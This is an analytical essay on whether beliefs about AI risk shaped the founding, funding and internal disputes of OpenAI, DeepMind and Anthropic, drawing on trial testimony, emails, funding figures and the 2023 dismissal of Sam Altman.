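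They could not agree on who would run the company. Musk wanted between 50 and 60 per cent of the shares and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he said this would change quickly as the board grew. He expected to have about a quarter of the influence on an eventual board of 16. In August, Shivon Zilis, then his liaison with OpenAI, told him the others were willing to give him nearly full control at first if he put in the hours, but insisted on an ironclad agreement that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk replied that this was very annoying and that the others should go and start a company.

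On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They reminded Musk that OpenAI's purpose was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They wrote that they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis would create one, so it was a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it related to his political goals. They also admitted that they had avoided the question of control because they were thinking about what their shares might be worth in two or three years.

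This is one of the most persuasive documents in the case about motive, because the two men were writing to the people they most needed, knew they might lose both, and confessed to something that made them look worse. Musk answered nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool paying for them to create a start-up. Altman replied the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

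Altman gave the jury a more dramatic account of the same negotiations. According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), he testified that his co-founders had asked Musk what would happen to his control of the company when he died, and that Musk replied that he had not thought about it much but perhaps should pass it to his children. Altman called this "a particularly hair-raising moment". Sutskever and Brockman did not mention the children in their email, though one might expect them to have included such a startling remark. Altman was also a defendant, recalling a conversation from nearly nine years earlier. The remark fits the co-founders' complaints at the time, but it is weaker evidence than the email, and the argument that they feared one-man rule does not depend on it.

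OpenAI had already told the story of the children in *The truth Elon left out*, a January 2026 blog post attacking Musk's use of the evidence. In the same post, OpenAI says Musk justified his demand for a majority of the shares partly by saying he wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a self-sustaining city on Mars. If OpenAI's account is accurate, a belief about humanity's future in space directly led Musk to ask for more money and more control of the company. Someone who thinks humanity needs a second planet, and that he is the man to pay for it, has a reason to want as much profit as he can get, which the commercial explanation misses by treating conviction and profit as rivals.

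### Brockman's private notes

Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's private notes before the trial. The passage they favoured most dates from September 2017, when Brockman was considering Musk's terms. Fortune (2026) quotes it from the judge's January order: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Brockman wrote that accepting the terms would ruin "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

Asked about this under oath, Brockman conceded that becoming a billionaire had been a secondary motive that "definitely mattered", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that at the trial he valued his stake at almost $30 billion, and that Molo asked why he had not given most of it to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

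The notes from November 2017 are harder to interpret. Brockman wrote that he and his colleagues could not tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they set up a "b-corp" (a for-profit company with a public purpose) three months later, "then it was a lie". He wrote that the true answer was that they wanted Musk out. He also wrote that taking the nonprofit from Musk and converting it without him would be wrong and "pretty morally bankrupt".

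Musk's lawyers took these lines as a confession. Fortune reports that Brockman and Altman had assured Musk at a meeting on 6 November that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. OpenAI replies that Brockman was deciding whether to accept Musk's conditions, and that he refused them because he did not want to deceive anyone. In the longer extracts OpenAI published, Brockman ranks three options: a for-profit company with suitable controls, a well-funded nonprofit, and leaving to start something else. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers thought the notes could support more than one interpretation, including Musk's claim of fraud, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026). She therefore sent the case to trial.

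The choice between these interpretations matters less for the question of motive than it did for the lawsuit. Brockman was writing privately, and he recorded both a wish to be very rich and a bad conscience. A man who cared only about money would not have needed to tell himself that a profitable plan was morally bankrupt. But his guilt was about the treatment of a colleague, not humanity's cosmic future. Sutskever used grander language. According to notes OpenAI published, he suggested on a call that September that the new company's mission should be to minimise existential risk "by building friendly AGI".

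Brockman also wondered how seriously to take Musk's own belief. Zilis had told him that Musk was not going to risk his personal fortune on OpenAI or give up on Mars. Brockman asked himself why not, if Musk really thought AGI would arrive first and change everything. The question is worth asking of anyone who says a technology will decide humanity's fate. Musk had by then given tens of millions of dollars and received no shares, but he had promised to cover any shortfall in reaching $1 billion.

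One possible answer is that Musk had stopped believing OpenAI could win. On 31 January 2018 he told the other founders that they were "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to run Tesla's AI work, proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla and paying for AGI with the profits from self-driving cars. Musk agreed the next day, writing that Tesla was the only company with any hope of catching up. He may have been right that only a large company could afford to compete, but the proposal also suited his own interests because he ran Tesla.

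Brockman had already answered the first of these messages, on the evening of 31 January, with a plan to expand OpenAI. He called "the moral high ground" its biggest tool and said that to keep it, OpenAI should try to stay a nonprofit and put more effort into safety, since it did not matter who won if everyone died. Musk left the board in February. That December he wrote to his former colleagues that OpenAI had no chance at all of mattering beside Google without dramatic change, and that humanity's future was unfortunately in the hands of "Demis" (OpenAI had redacted the name, but it appears in the exhibit on The Tech Emails Files). He still feared DeepMind, though he held no shares in OpenAI and had already lost the argument about Tesla.

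### A lost power struggle

OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that Musk had lost a power struggle and was suing out of "sour grapes". He said that the defendants had succeeded without Musk, and that Musk sued because he now had a competitor to promote. Savitt also argued that Musk had cared most about beating Google, whether or not through a nonprofit. Altman testified that he thought Musk was jealous.

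Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reports that Savitt suggested in cross-examination that Musk became most concerned about safety when somebody else was in charge. Musk had told the jury that AI would be safe only if the people building it did not have to make money, but he then acknowledged that xAI was for-profit. He said in his defence that he had never opposed a for-profit arm that limited investors' returns, served the nonprofit and closed once somebody had built AGI.

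The emails weaken both men's accounts somewhat. Musk was ready in 2017 to turn OpenAI into a company in which he held most of the shares, so he cannot have thought that profit alone made AI unsafe. But resentment of OpenAI's success cannot explain why he helped to found it, because in 2015 it had not yet succeeded at anything. In February 2016, well before the power struggle he lost, he was already complaining of what sounds like severe stress about DeepMind. OpenAI's claim that Musk sued out of jealousy could be true even if he helped to start the laboratory out of fear.

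The court did not decide between them, because on 18 May 2026 the nine jurors found unanimously, after two hours, that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed Musk's claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) explains that Musk had three years to sue. He filed in February 2024 and said he had learned the full extent of the change only in 2022, when Microsoft was preparing to invest $10 billion. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reports that OpenAI pointed out it had announced its for-profit subsidiary in 2019. The emails support OpenAI on this point, since Altman sent Musk a draft of the announcement that March. Musk's only request was that it make clear he had no financial interest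 in the new company.

The jurors never decided whether anyone had betrayed a charity. The Decoder (2026) reports that they answered only the questions about timing, and that Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. A full verdict would have settled whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust and whether the defendants broke it. It would not have shown whether the founders sincerely feared extinction, because a founder could break a trust despite that fear or honour one only to protect his reputation.

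### Why start with a nonprofit

The founders' fear that a single company would control AGI is easier to document than any other belief in the case. Altman had written about the dangers of superhuman AI before he proposed the laboratory, and both he and Musk wrote privately about keeping AGI out of Google's sole control. If AGI was coming anyway and Google was likely to control it, the obvious response was to build a competitor, and a nonprofit would be less likely to become a second Google. Someone who only wanted to profit from AI in 2015 would have had better options, because Facebook and Google were hiring the same researchers into ordinary companies, and donors to OpenAI got no shares.

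This makes belief a good explanation for the founding, but the belief was mainly about power. A person could share it without caring whether intelligence ever left the solar system. Musk's concern for the "flicker of consciousness" is a cosmic value and may be why he cared so much, but the evidence for it is largely what he told his biographer and the jury years later. Altman, who proposed the laboratory, gave a reason that an ordinary opponent of monopolies could accept if he thought AGI was possible.

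The same belief explains much less about what OpenAI did next. The founders were as afraid of an AGI dictatorship in September 2017 as they had been in 2015, and probably more so. But their estimate of the cost had changed, and they all became willing to consider a for-profit company as a result. Their fear still gave Sutskever and Brockman a reason to refuse Musk's terms at the risk of losing their largest donor. But Brockman had also written that those terms would ruin the economics, so he might have refused them anyway.

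## Who funded the labs and what the money bought

Musk was OpenAI's largest early donor, giving roughly $38 million, but he could not get control of it in 2017. People with strong beliefs about humanity's future also paid for the first years of DeepMind and Anthropic. Their money is tiny compared with what Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the stock market have put in since. But early money can matter more than its size suggests if nobody else would have provided it.

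### DeepMind and the Singularity Summit

Kurzweil and Thiel started the Singularity Summit in 2006 as a yearly conference under the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018). Yudkowsky worked at the institute, which then hoped to build a "friendly AI" itself and later became MIRI.

In *Genius Makers*, Metz describes how Hassabis and Legg used the 2010 summit to get into a party at Thiel's house, where Hassabis talked to him about chess instead of pitching. That got them a proper meeting, and Thiel later supplied about £1.4 million of DeepMind's first £2 million. Tallinn, whom Yudkowsky's essays had persuaded that AI could be dangerous, invested soon afterwards. In 2012 he co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge.

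Of the three labs, DeepMind most plausibly owes its existence to believers' money. It did not plan to have a product for years, and in 2010 few investors took AGI seriously. The summit brought the founders into the same room as the few rich people who thought AGI was possible. Thiel may have wanted a large return as much as a better future, and Google paid a reported $650 million for the company in 2014. Other investors followed Thiel, including Horizons Ventures, the firm of Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing, so DeepMind might have found its money elsewhere after a delay.

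Any influence Thiel and Tallinn had through their shares ended when Google bought them out. In 2019 Google waived about £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it, roughly 550 times the first £2 million.

Tallinn has said that he invested in AI companies partly to displace investors who did not care about safety, and to be able to talk to the people there. These aims are in tension. If DeepMind could have raised the same amount elsewhere, his investment did not bring AGI any closer, but the founders had little need to listen to him. If it could not, he had some leverage but was also helping to build the technology he feared.

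### OpenAI's donors

OpenAI announced $1 billion in pledges at its launch, but later said the nonprofit had received only about $130 million in donations. Musk, who gave mainly out of fear of Google, supplied nearly 30 per cent of that. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI another $30 million over three years, and its director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy, long the largest funder of effective altruist causes, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

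Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that OpenAI was really getting an endorsement from Open Philanthropy, a foundation known for worrying about AI, because the foundation's $30 million grant hardly mattered to an organisation with $1 billion in pledges. By his count, the grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. The endorsement was probably worth something, especially in hiring. But the money mattered too, because most of the pledged $1 billion never arrived and the $30 million turned out to be nearly a quarter of everything the nonprofit raised.

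The effect of such a grant depends on how much other money the recipient has. Suppose that each experiment costs $1 million and has a one per cent chance of producing a result impressive enough to attract a big investor. For a lab with no other money, a $30 million grant pays for 30 experiments, which give a 26 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰). If the lab can already afford 100 experiments, another 30 raise its chance from 63 to 73 per cent. If it can afford 1,000, they add almost nothing. OpenAI, with donations of about $130 million, was closest to the lab that can afford 100. Running short of money would not have closed it. Its founders were already discussing a for-profit company in the summer of 2017, and without the grant they would probably have gone to investors sooner.

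Karnofsky stayed on the board until 2021, after the grant had ended. In the same year Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, became a director, and she later voted to dismiss Altman. It is hard to establish what Karnofsky achieved on the board, because boards keep their discussions confidential and the grant was not his only connection with OpenAI. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with Dario, who was then a researcher at OpenAI and also advised the foundation. If OpenAI did more safety research in those years, the researchers' own interest would explain the increase at least as well as the grant.

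Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023, a hundred times what all the donors had given.

### Anthropic's first investors

In May 2021, Anthropic announced that it had raised $124 million (Anthropic 2021). Tallinn led the round. The other investors included Moskovitz, the trader James McClave, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a foundation close to effective altruism. Dario Amodei said he was thrilled to have investors who supported the company's mission, and that it expected to "concentrate on research in the immediate term".

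The investors' money seems to have bought time to work without a product. The founders brought the research agenda with them. Anthropic planned to make large models easier to interpret and steer, and its announcement listed the team's earlier work on interpreting neural networks and learning from human preferences.

Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led Anthropic's next funding round, which raised $580 million in 2022. His colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh also invested, as did Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Anthropic had about 40 staff at the time, so the round came to more than $14 million per employee. The company planned to spend the money on infrastructure for large experiments.

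About $500 million of this came from FTX, which collapsed that November. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of defrauding its customers. In 2024, when he was in prison, the bankrupt exchange's administrators sold its stake of nearly 8 per cent in Anthropic for about $1.3 billion. The largest buyer was an Abu Dhabi state fund. Anthropic kept the money FTX had invested, but the shares now belonged to investors with no known interest in Bankman-Fried's philosophy. Amodei has said that he sold Bankman-Fried non-voting shares and kept him off the board.

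### How the believers' share shrank

Anthropic did not publish what each investor paid, so the share of its total funding that came from ideologically motivated backers has to be estimated. The estimates below count all the money from the first two rounds as ideological, which is too generous because it includes money from Schmidt and from investors the company did not name.

| Date | First two rounds | Total raised | Believers' share |
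|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | $0.124 billion | $0.124 billion | at most 100% |
| March 2024 | $0.704 billion | at least $4.7 billion | at most 15% |
| November 2026 | $0.704 billion | $167–248 billion | about 0.3–0.4% |

By March 2024, three years after Anthropic was founded, Amazon had invested $4 billion in it. Google and several venture capital firms had also invested, so the true share was below 15 per cent.

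Anthropic had raised $141 billion before it listed its shares, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a further private sale of $26 billion at the listing price, bringing the total to $167 billion. The public offering that November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). However, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) allows existing shareholders to sell in the offering too, and the company receives nothing from those sales. Its total would reach $248 billion only if it had sold every share itself.

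If believers supplied only half of the first two rounds, all three percentages would halve and the fall would be equally steep. Later investments by believers would have to total billions of dollars to change the last row much.

An investor's share of a company's funding is a poor guide to how much of the company it owns, because the price of a stake depends on when and how the investor bought it. Google has paid about $33 billion for 13.4 per cent of Anthropic, while Amazon has paid about $18 billion for 14.6 per cent. Tallinn invested much earlier than either, so he almost certainly got a far larger stake per dollar.

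The calculation also leaves out the possibility that, without the first money, there might have been no Anthropic for Amazon to invest in. But ordinary venture capitalists would probably have backed Anthropic's founders, though they would probably have wanted a product sooner. Several of those founders had just built GPT-3, the most impressive language model of its day, whereas DeepMind's founders had been asking people to fund a fringe idea.

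### What the later investors bought

Anthropic (2025) described itself as "the leading intelligence platform for enterprises, developers, and power users" in September 2025, when ICONIQ, Fidelity and Lightspeed led its $13 billion funding round. In 2021 it had called itself "an AI safety and research company". Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly in the document for its stock market listing and plays down how much it would give up for safety. The change in tone is weak evidence that Anthropic's beliefs changed, because it had as much reason to emphasize safety to Tallinn as it did to emphasize customers to Fidelity.

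Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, but they also gained a very large customer. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses the computing capacity. These commitments total about four and a half times what the two companies have invested. Both companies also resell Anthropic's models and keep a fee. Lichtenberg reports that cloud marketplaces, including Microsoft's, accounted for about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

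The contracts behind these investments give the later backers leverage that the early ones seem to have lacked. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. The chipmaker Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic $42 billion that it can use only to rent chips from Broadcom. Neither arrangement requires anyone to hold a view about the future of intelligence. A revenue target may well affect a company's decisions more than a shareholder's philosophy does, because a company that misses it could wait longer for billions of dollars or lose them.

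Anthropic's need for chips also made it a customer of Musk's. According to Engadget's *The SpaceX IPO plans are now public*, it agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use xAI's data centres, or about $45 billion over three years. At that rate, the total Anthropic raised in its first two funding rounds would pay for 17 days of use.

Musk wants superintelligence to spread to the stars, and SpaceX's plans include up to a million satellites for computing in orbit, whereas Amodei avoids such talk. The two men also run competing labs. They still made the deal, and commercial reasons fully explain it, since Musk's company had computers to rent out and Amodei's needed them. Both men could still be sincere. Someone who thinks careful labs must keep up with careless ones has to get chips from somewhere, and someone who wants to pay for a city on Mars can put the rent toward it.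 The deal also required little trust because either company can leave on 90 days' notice, so the firm commitment at any moment is closer to $4 billion than $45 billion.

### Why a funder's belief proves little about the recipient

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded, published an open letter calling for a pause, and he signed it. Anthropic did not announce a pause, although Tallinn had led its first funding round less than two years earlier.

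Gebru and Torres treat money passing from believers to labs as evidence that the beliefs shaped the labs. But funders look for recipients who already agree with them, so the agreement may predate the money. Tallinn and the Amodeis all worried about AI before 2021, and presumably would have kept worrying if they had never met. Recipients can also influence funders, as Dario Amodei may have done when he advised Open Philanthropy while working at OpenAI. One person's money can also support opposing causes. Thiel invested in DeepMind and gave to the Singularity Institute, whose co-founder, Yudkowsky, now wants to stop the kind of work DeepMind does.

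A decision that changed because of the funder would be better evidence of influence. A founder might drop a plan after a donor objected, or accept a condition he would have refused with another offer available. Musk's threat in September 2017 to stop funding OpenAI comes closest, since OpenAI did not announce a for-profit subsidiary until after he had left. But any donor in his position might have made the same threat, whatever they believed about humanity's cosmic future.

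### Safety research and the founders' pledges

Believers have also paid researchers outside the labs. In January 2015, months before he agreed to help start OpenAI, Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Pueyo notes that some people saw the gift as an attempt to pre-empt bad publicity for AI. Musk had less reason to do that than most technology executives because he did not yet have an AI lab, though Tesla was already selling driver-assistance software.

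Grants can affect a lab without giving the donor any power over it. A foundation that pays for a student's doctorate in AI safety may change what a company works on five years later, if the company hires the student. This influence might last longer than a board seat, but it is very hard to trace because nobody knows what the student would have studied otherwise.

Anthropic's seven founders may soon become larger donors than any of the people who first funded them. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. Together they own about 1.69 billion shares, so the pledges are worth $112 billion at the listing price of $83. In its filing, Anthropic describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided when or to whom they will give, and they cannot sell most of their shares for up to a year after the listing.

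If Anthropic's founders keep their 80 per cent giving pledge, it will be one of the costliest financial decisions anyone at an AI lab has made. Each founder would still have about $4 billion on average. They would not have to give up control, since *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) explains that a founder needs to keep only 2 per cent of their shares to go on helping to direct the founders' special vote. In January 2026, Dario Amodei gave as his reason that extreme concentration of wealth would "break society". Many people share that worry about inequality, and the pledges do not show any belief about humanity's cosmic future.

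Employees' donations are better evidence of who joined the company. About half of the staff take part in a scheme under which Anthropic adds three shares for every share that longer-serving employees pledge to charity, and one for every share that newer staff pledge. The offer benefits only people who give, so it favours recruits who already meant to. Canelakes cites TechCrunch's estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, to which the company would add $53 billion. If every pledge qualifies for one of the two rates, longer-serving staff must have made about two thirds of the pledges by value. Early recruits may have been more altruistic than later ones, but they also had more stock to give and a better match.

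Anthropic has separately put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $74 billion a few days after the listing, into a Public Benefit Fund. The company owns the fund outright and has not announced when it will start paying the money out.

Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety. A tenth of the pledges from Anthropic's founders alone would be more than $11 billion, several hundred times Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. Researchers who took the money might then have to judge the safety of Anthropic's models while their funding depended on the company's share price.

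## Internal disputes at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Disputes between colleagues sometimes forced people to choose between a belief and something else they wanted. Investors' money rarely did, because investors mostly backed founders who already agreed with them. Testimony and reporting make it possible to reconstruct three of these disputes: DeepMind's long attempt to limit Google's control, the departure from OpenAI of the people who founded Anthropic, and the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023.

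### DeepMind's bid for independence

Hassabis had three possible buyers for DeepMind before he sold it to Google in early 2014. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote the Hassabis biography *The Infinity Machine*, described them in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*. Google was very interested, and Hassabis had dinner with Mark Zuckerberg largely to hurry Google along. Zuckerberg was thrilled about AI but just as thrilled about augmented reality and 3-D printing when Hassabis mentioned them, so Hassabis stopped taking him seriously. Elon Musk, who also tried to buy the company, had told Hassabis that a Mars colony would keep humanity safe if anything went wrong on Earth. Hassabis had answered that an AI could build its own rocket and follow him there. He turned Musk down because Musk did not have enough computing power.

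Musk was probably the most frightened of the three about what AI might do to humanity, but Hassabis needed an owner with computers, so he and his co-founders tried to address the danger in the contract. 9to5Google, drawing on a profile in the Economist's magazine *1843*, reports that Google and DeepMind signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. The agreement prevented Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built. Google may have agreed because its leaders shared the founders' worries, or because AGI seemed so remote that the promise would never restrict them.

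DeepMind would not say who sat on the board. According to Isaacson's biography of Musk, Musk hosted the board's first meeting at SpaceX, and his chief of staff recalled that Musk concluded Google's people did not intend to accept limits on their power. The meeting took place in 2015, when Musk was already planning OpenAI with Altman, so he may have expected to be disappointed. Among DeepMind's leaders, Mustafa Suleyman was the most eager to press Google for such a board, according to *Book review*, a blogger's post about Mallaby's biography.

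DeepMind's managers then spent years asking for more independence. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), they proposed several arrangements, including a partial spin-out and a legal structure that nonprofit groups use. Google's parent company, Alphabet, called off the talks in late April 2021. An ethics board would still review DeepMind's work, but most of its members would be Google executives.

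According to the Journal, the founders argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Altman and Musk had used the same argument against Google when they started OpenAI, and it again concerns power rather than humanity's cosmic future. Many of the people who set out to build AGI also feared it. Mallaby says every early AI lab began with people saying they must not destroy humanity.

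Managers of a newly acquired company often want more freedom, whatever they believe, and a partial spin-out might have made DeepMind's managers richer. Their proposal for a nonprofit structure is harder to explain by self-interest, because it would probably have limited what they could earn from AGI. But they lost nothing by proposing it, and Google never gave them the chance to show which arrangement they would have accepted.

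Google could refuse because DeepMind had nowhere else to go. By Mallaby's account, Google was putting nearly a billion dollars a year into research in London. The founders had been able to demand conditions in 2014, when other buyers were interested, but lost that leverage when they sold. They could still have resigned, but Suleyman moved to a policy job at Google in 2019 and Hassabis stayed at DeepMind. Hassabis may have stayed because he thought AGI was coming and that he would build it more carefully than others, for which he needed Google's computers, but he may also have liked running a well-funded laboratory.

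Competition ended what was left of DeepMind's independence. A few months after ChatGPT came out, Hassabis told Mallaby that it was wartime and that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn". In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to respond faster.

### The departure of Anthropic's founders

Dario Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he denied that they had left over Microsoft's investment or the decision to sell AI models. He said it is unproductive to argue with somebody else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. Drew, a reporter at The Information, similarly attributes the departure to differences over how to run an AI start-up when the technology was advancing fast and might be dangerous.

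*Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, connects safety with trust. In Hao's account, Amodei took the possibility that AI would devastate civilisation much more seriously than Altman did. She writes that Altman had not been open about the Microsoft deal and tended to tell people what they wanted to hear, so they discovered too late that he had misled them. Amodei thought this behaviour, which another executive might have put down to ordinary office politics, could endanger humanity.

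Anthropic now has a commercial reason to prefer this version. A Wall Street Journal investigation by Keach Hagey, carried by To Vima (2026), reports that Anthropic's internal brand strategy presents the company as the "healthy alternative" to its competitors. Kahn reports in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* that the company's emphasis on safety is helping it win large business customers. Statements and actions from before Anthropic existed are therefore better evidence than the founders' later interviews.

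Hagey spoke to current and former employees of both companies. The earliest disagreement she describes was about policy and dates from early 2016, when Amodei was sharing a house in San Francisco with Daniela and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky. Greg Brockman, who often visited, argued that the people building AI had to tell every American what was coming. Amodei and Karnofsky doubted it was wise to broadcast the most dramatic forecasts, and Amodei preferred to tell the government first. In the autumn of 2017, after Amodei had joined OpenAI, an adviser he had hired suggested the lab might help companies and governments coordinate over advanced AI. Brockman saw this as a way to raise money and proposed that OpenAI sell AGI to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, so as not to upset the balance between them. Amodei thought selling it to Russia and China would be close to treason,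 and he considered quitting.

This happened three years before he left and before most of the quarrels over rank. It suggests he would have given up his job over a conviction, although the conviction was about national security as much as humanity's future, and OpenAI dropped the idea before he had to decide.

Most of what Hagey reports from the following years is about status. Amodei, then research director, did not want Brockman working on the project that produced the GPT models, and Daniela, who helped to lead it, offered to step down rather than let him join. Amodei was angry that Brockman and Altman had not told him they were going to meet Barack Obama. When Altman promoted Amodei in 2019, he promised the board that Amodei would get as much publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. A few months later, Altman accused both Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback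 about him. He said another executive had told him this, but when Daniela called the executive into the room, she knew nothing about it. Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis began shouting at him.

Altman eventually went to Dario Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei wanted to report directly to the board and said he could not work with Brockman. Sutskever later described the demands more harshly, writing in a 2023 memo that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. When lawyers questioned him about the memo in *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever testified that these demands seemed unfair but admitted that he did not know the exact conditions. He had sided with Brockman in the quarrel.

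The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's tobacco industry approach* presents Hagey's story as a timeline in which a conflict between caution and growth gradually became one about trust, power and recognition. The real sequence was probably less tidy, since Brockman decided only years later that a 2016 conversation had revealed a basic difference between OpenAI and Anthropic.

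None of Amodei's reported conditions for staying at OpenAI was explicitly about safety. If Altman had accepted them, Amodei might have stayed without any change to how the company tested its models. But the conditions fit fear about as well as ambition, because someone who thought careless research could kill everybody would also want to run the research, and would want direct access to the board if he did not trust the chief executive.

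In a memo he wrote during his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei distinguished market companies, which try to improve the world by selling useful products, from public-good companies, which do safety research and address the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He considered OpenAI a market company and thought the ideal mix was 75 per cent public good and 25 per cent market. He may have been trying to persuade colleagues to follow him, but the memo would have persuaded only people who cared about safety research. A feud between Amodei and Brockman cannot easily explain why so many others left, though some may have gone out of loyalty to Amodei.

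The founders also left without any idea how they would make money, Amodei told Kahn. Several of them had just built GPT-3, so they were not risking unemployment, but they could have used that reputation to join a richer company.

Beliefs about humanity's future explain the company Anthropic's founders built better than they explain why the founders left OpenAI. Executives often leave companies after losing power struggles, and Amodei might have left even if he had never thought about extinction. But he would then have been less likely to start a company without a product and plan to spend its first years on safety research. Altman won the struggle at OpenAI, keeping his job, his co-founder and his strategy. The departure also gave OpenAI a new competitor, which was not obviously good for safety. According to *Book review*, OpenAI released ChatGPT hastily because of a false rumour that Anthropic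 was about to release a similar product.

### Why the board dismissed Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman as chief executive. Sutskever, Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, voted for it. They also removed Brockman from the board. In public, they said only that Altman had not been consistently candid with them.

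Many people assumed that the real reason was ideological. Hao writes that people around the labs had begun to speak of "Doomers", who wanted to slow AI down, and "Boomers", who wanted to speed it up. Some thought the two groups were fighting for control of OpenAI, and that a nonprofit that had started out with "Doomer" ideas was losing to "Boomers" as its for-profit arm put more weight on making money. On this view, the effective altruists on the board tried to stop an accelerationist before he went too far.

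Some evidence supports this story. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and McCauley had been a trustee of a leading effective altruist charity. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. On the weekend after the dismissal, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified in a deposition that the other directors were much more supportive of this than he was, and that Toner seemed the most supportive. He said he did not know whether she had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. Marketing AI Institute reports that Toner disputed the claim that she had suggested the merger. Practical obstacles ended the talks almost immediately.

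Sutskever's part in Altman's dismissal is the main problem with the ideological explanation. He had been considering removing Altman for at least a year and was waiting until most of the directors were no longer obviously friendly to Altman. He got his opportunity when several directors left in 2023. At the independent directors' request, he sent them a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of lying persistently, undermining his executives and setting them against each other. He used a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he did not send the memo to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

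Sutskever was hardly an ally of the effective altruists. In 2023, he seldom dealt with Toner or McCauley before he raised his complaints. He thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish an article like Toner's, and at one point supported removing her from the board. He was also "very unhappy" about the idea of merging with Anthropic. He would have been an unlikely leader for a faction trying to slow AI down, although he and Toner could still agree that Altman was dishonest.

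The other directors gave similar reasons under oath for removing Altman. Toner testified that there was no single cause, but a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). McCauley spoke of lies, resistance to oversight and repeated crises that stemmed from Altman's behaviour, and said the board had heard that others at the company were copying his dishonesty (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

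Most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's technology chief. She testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026). *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she also accused him of lying to her about the safety standards for a new model.

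This complaint predated 2023. In 2018 Altman had promised Amodei that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. Amodei then learned from Brockman that Altman had told the two of them they could fire him if they thought he was doing a bad job. Amodei and Sutskever took opposite sides in the fights that followed and don't seem to have agreed about how to run OpenAI, but each came to believe that Altman had misled him. So the directors probably didn't invent the complaint to hide an ideological motive.

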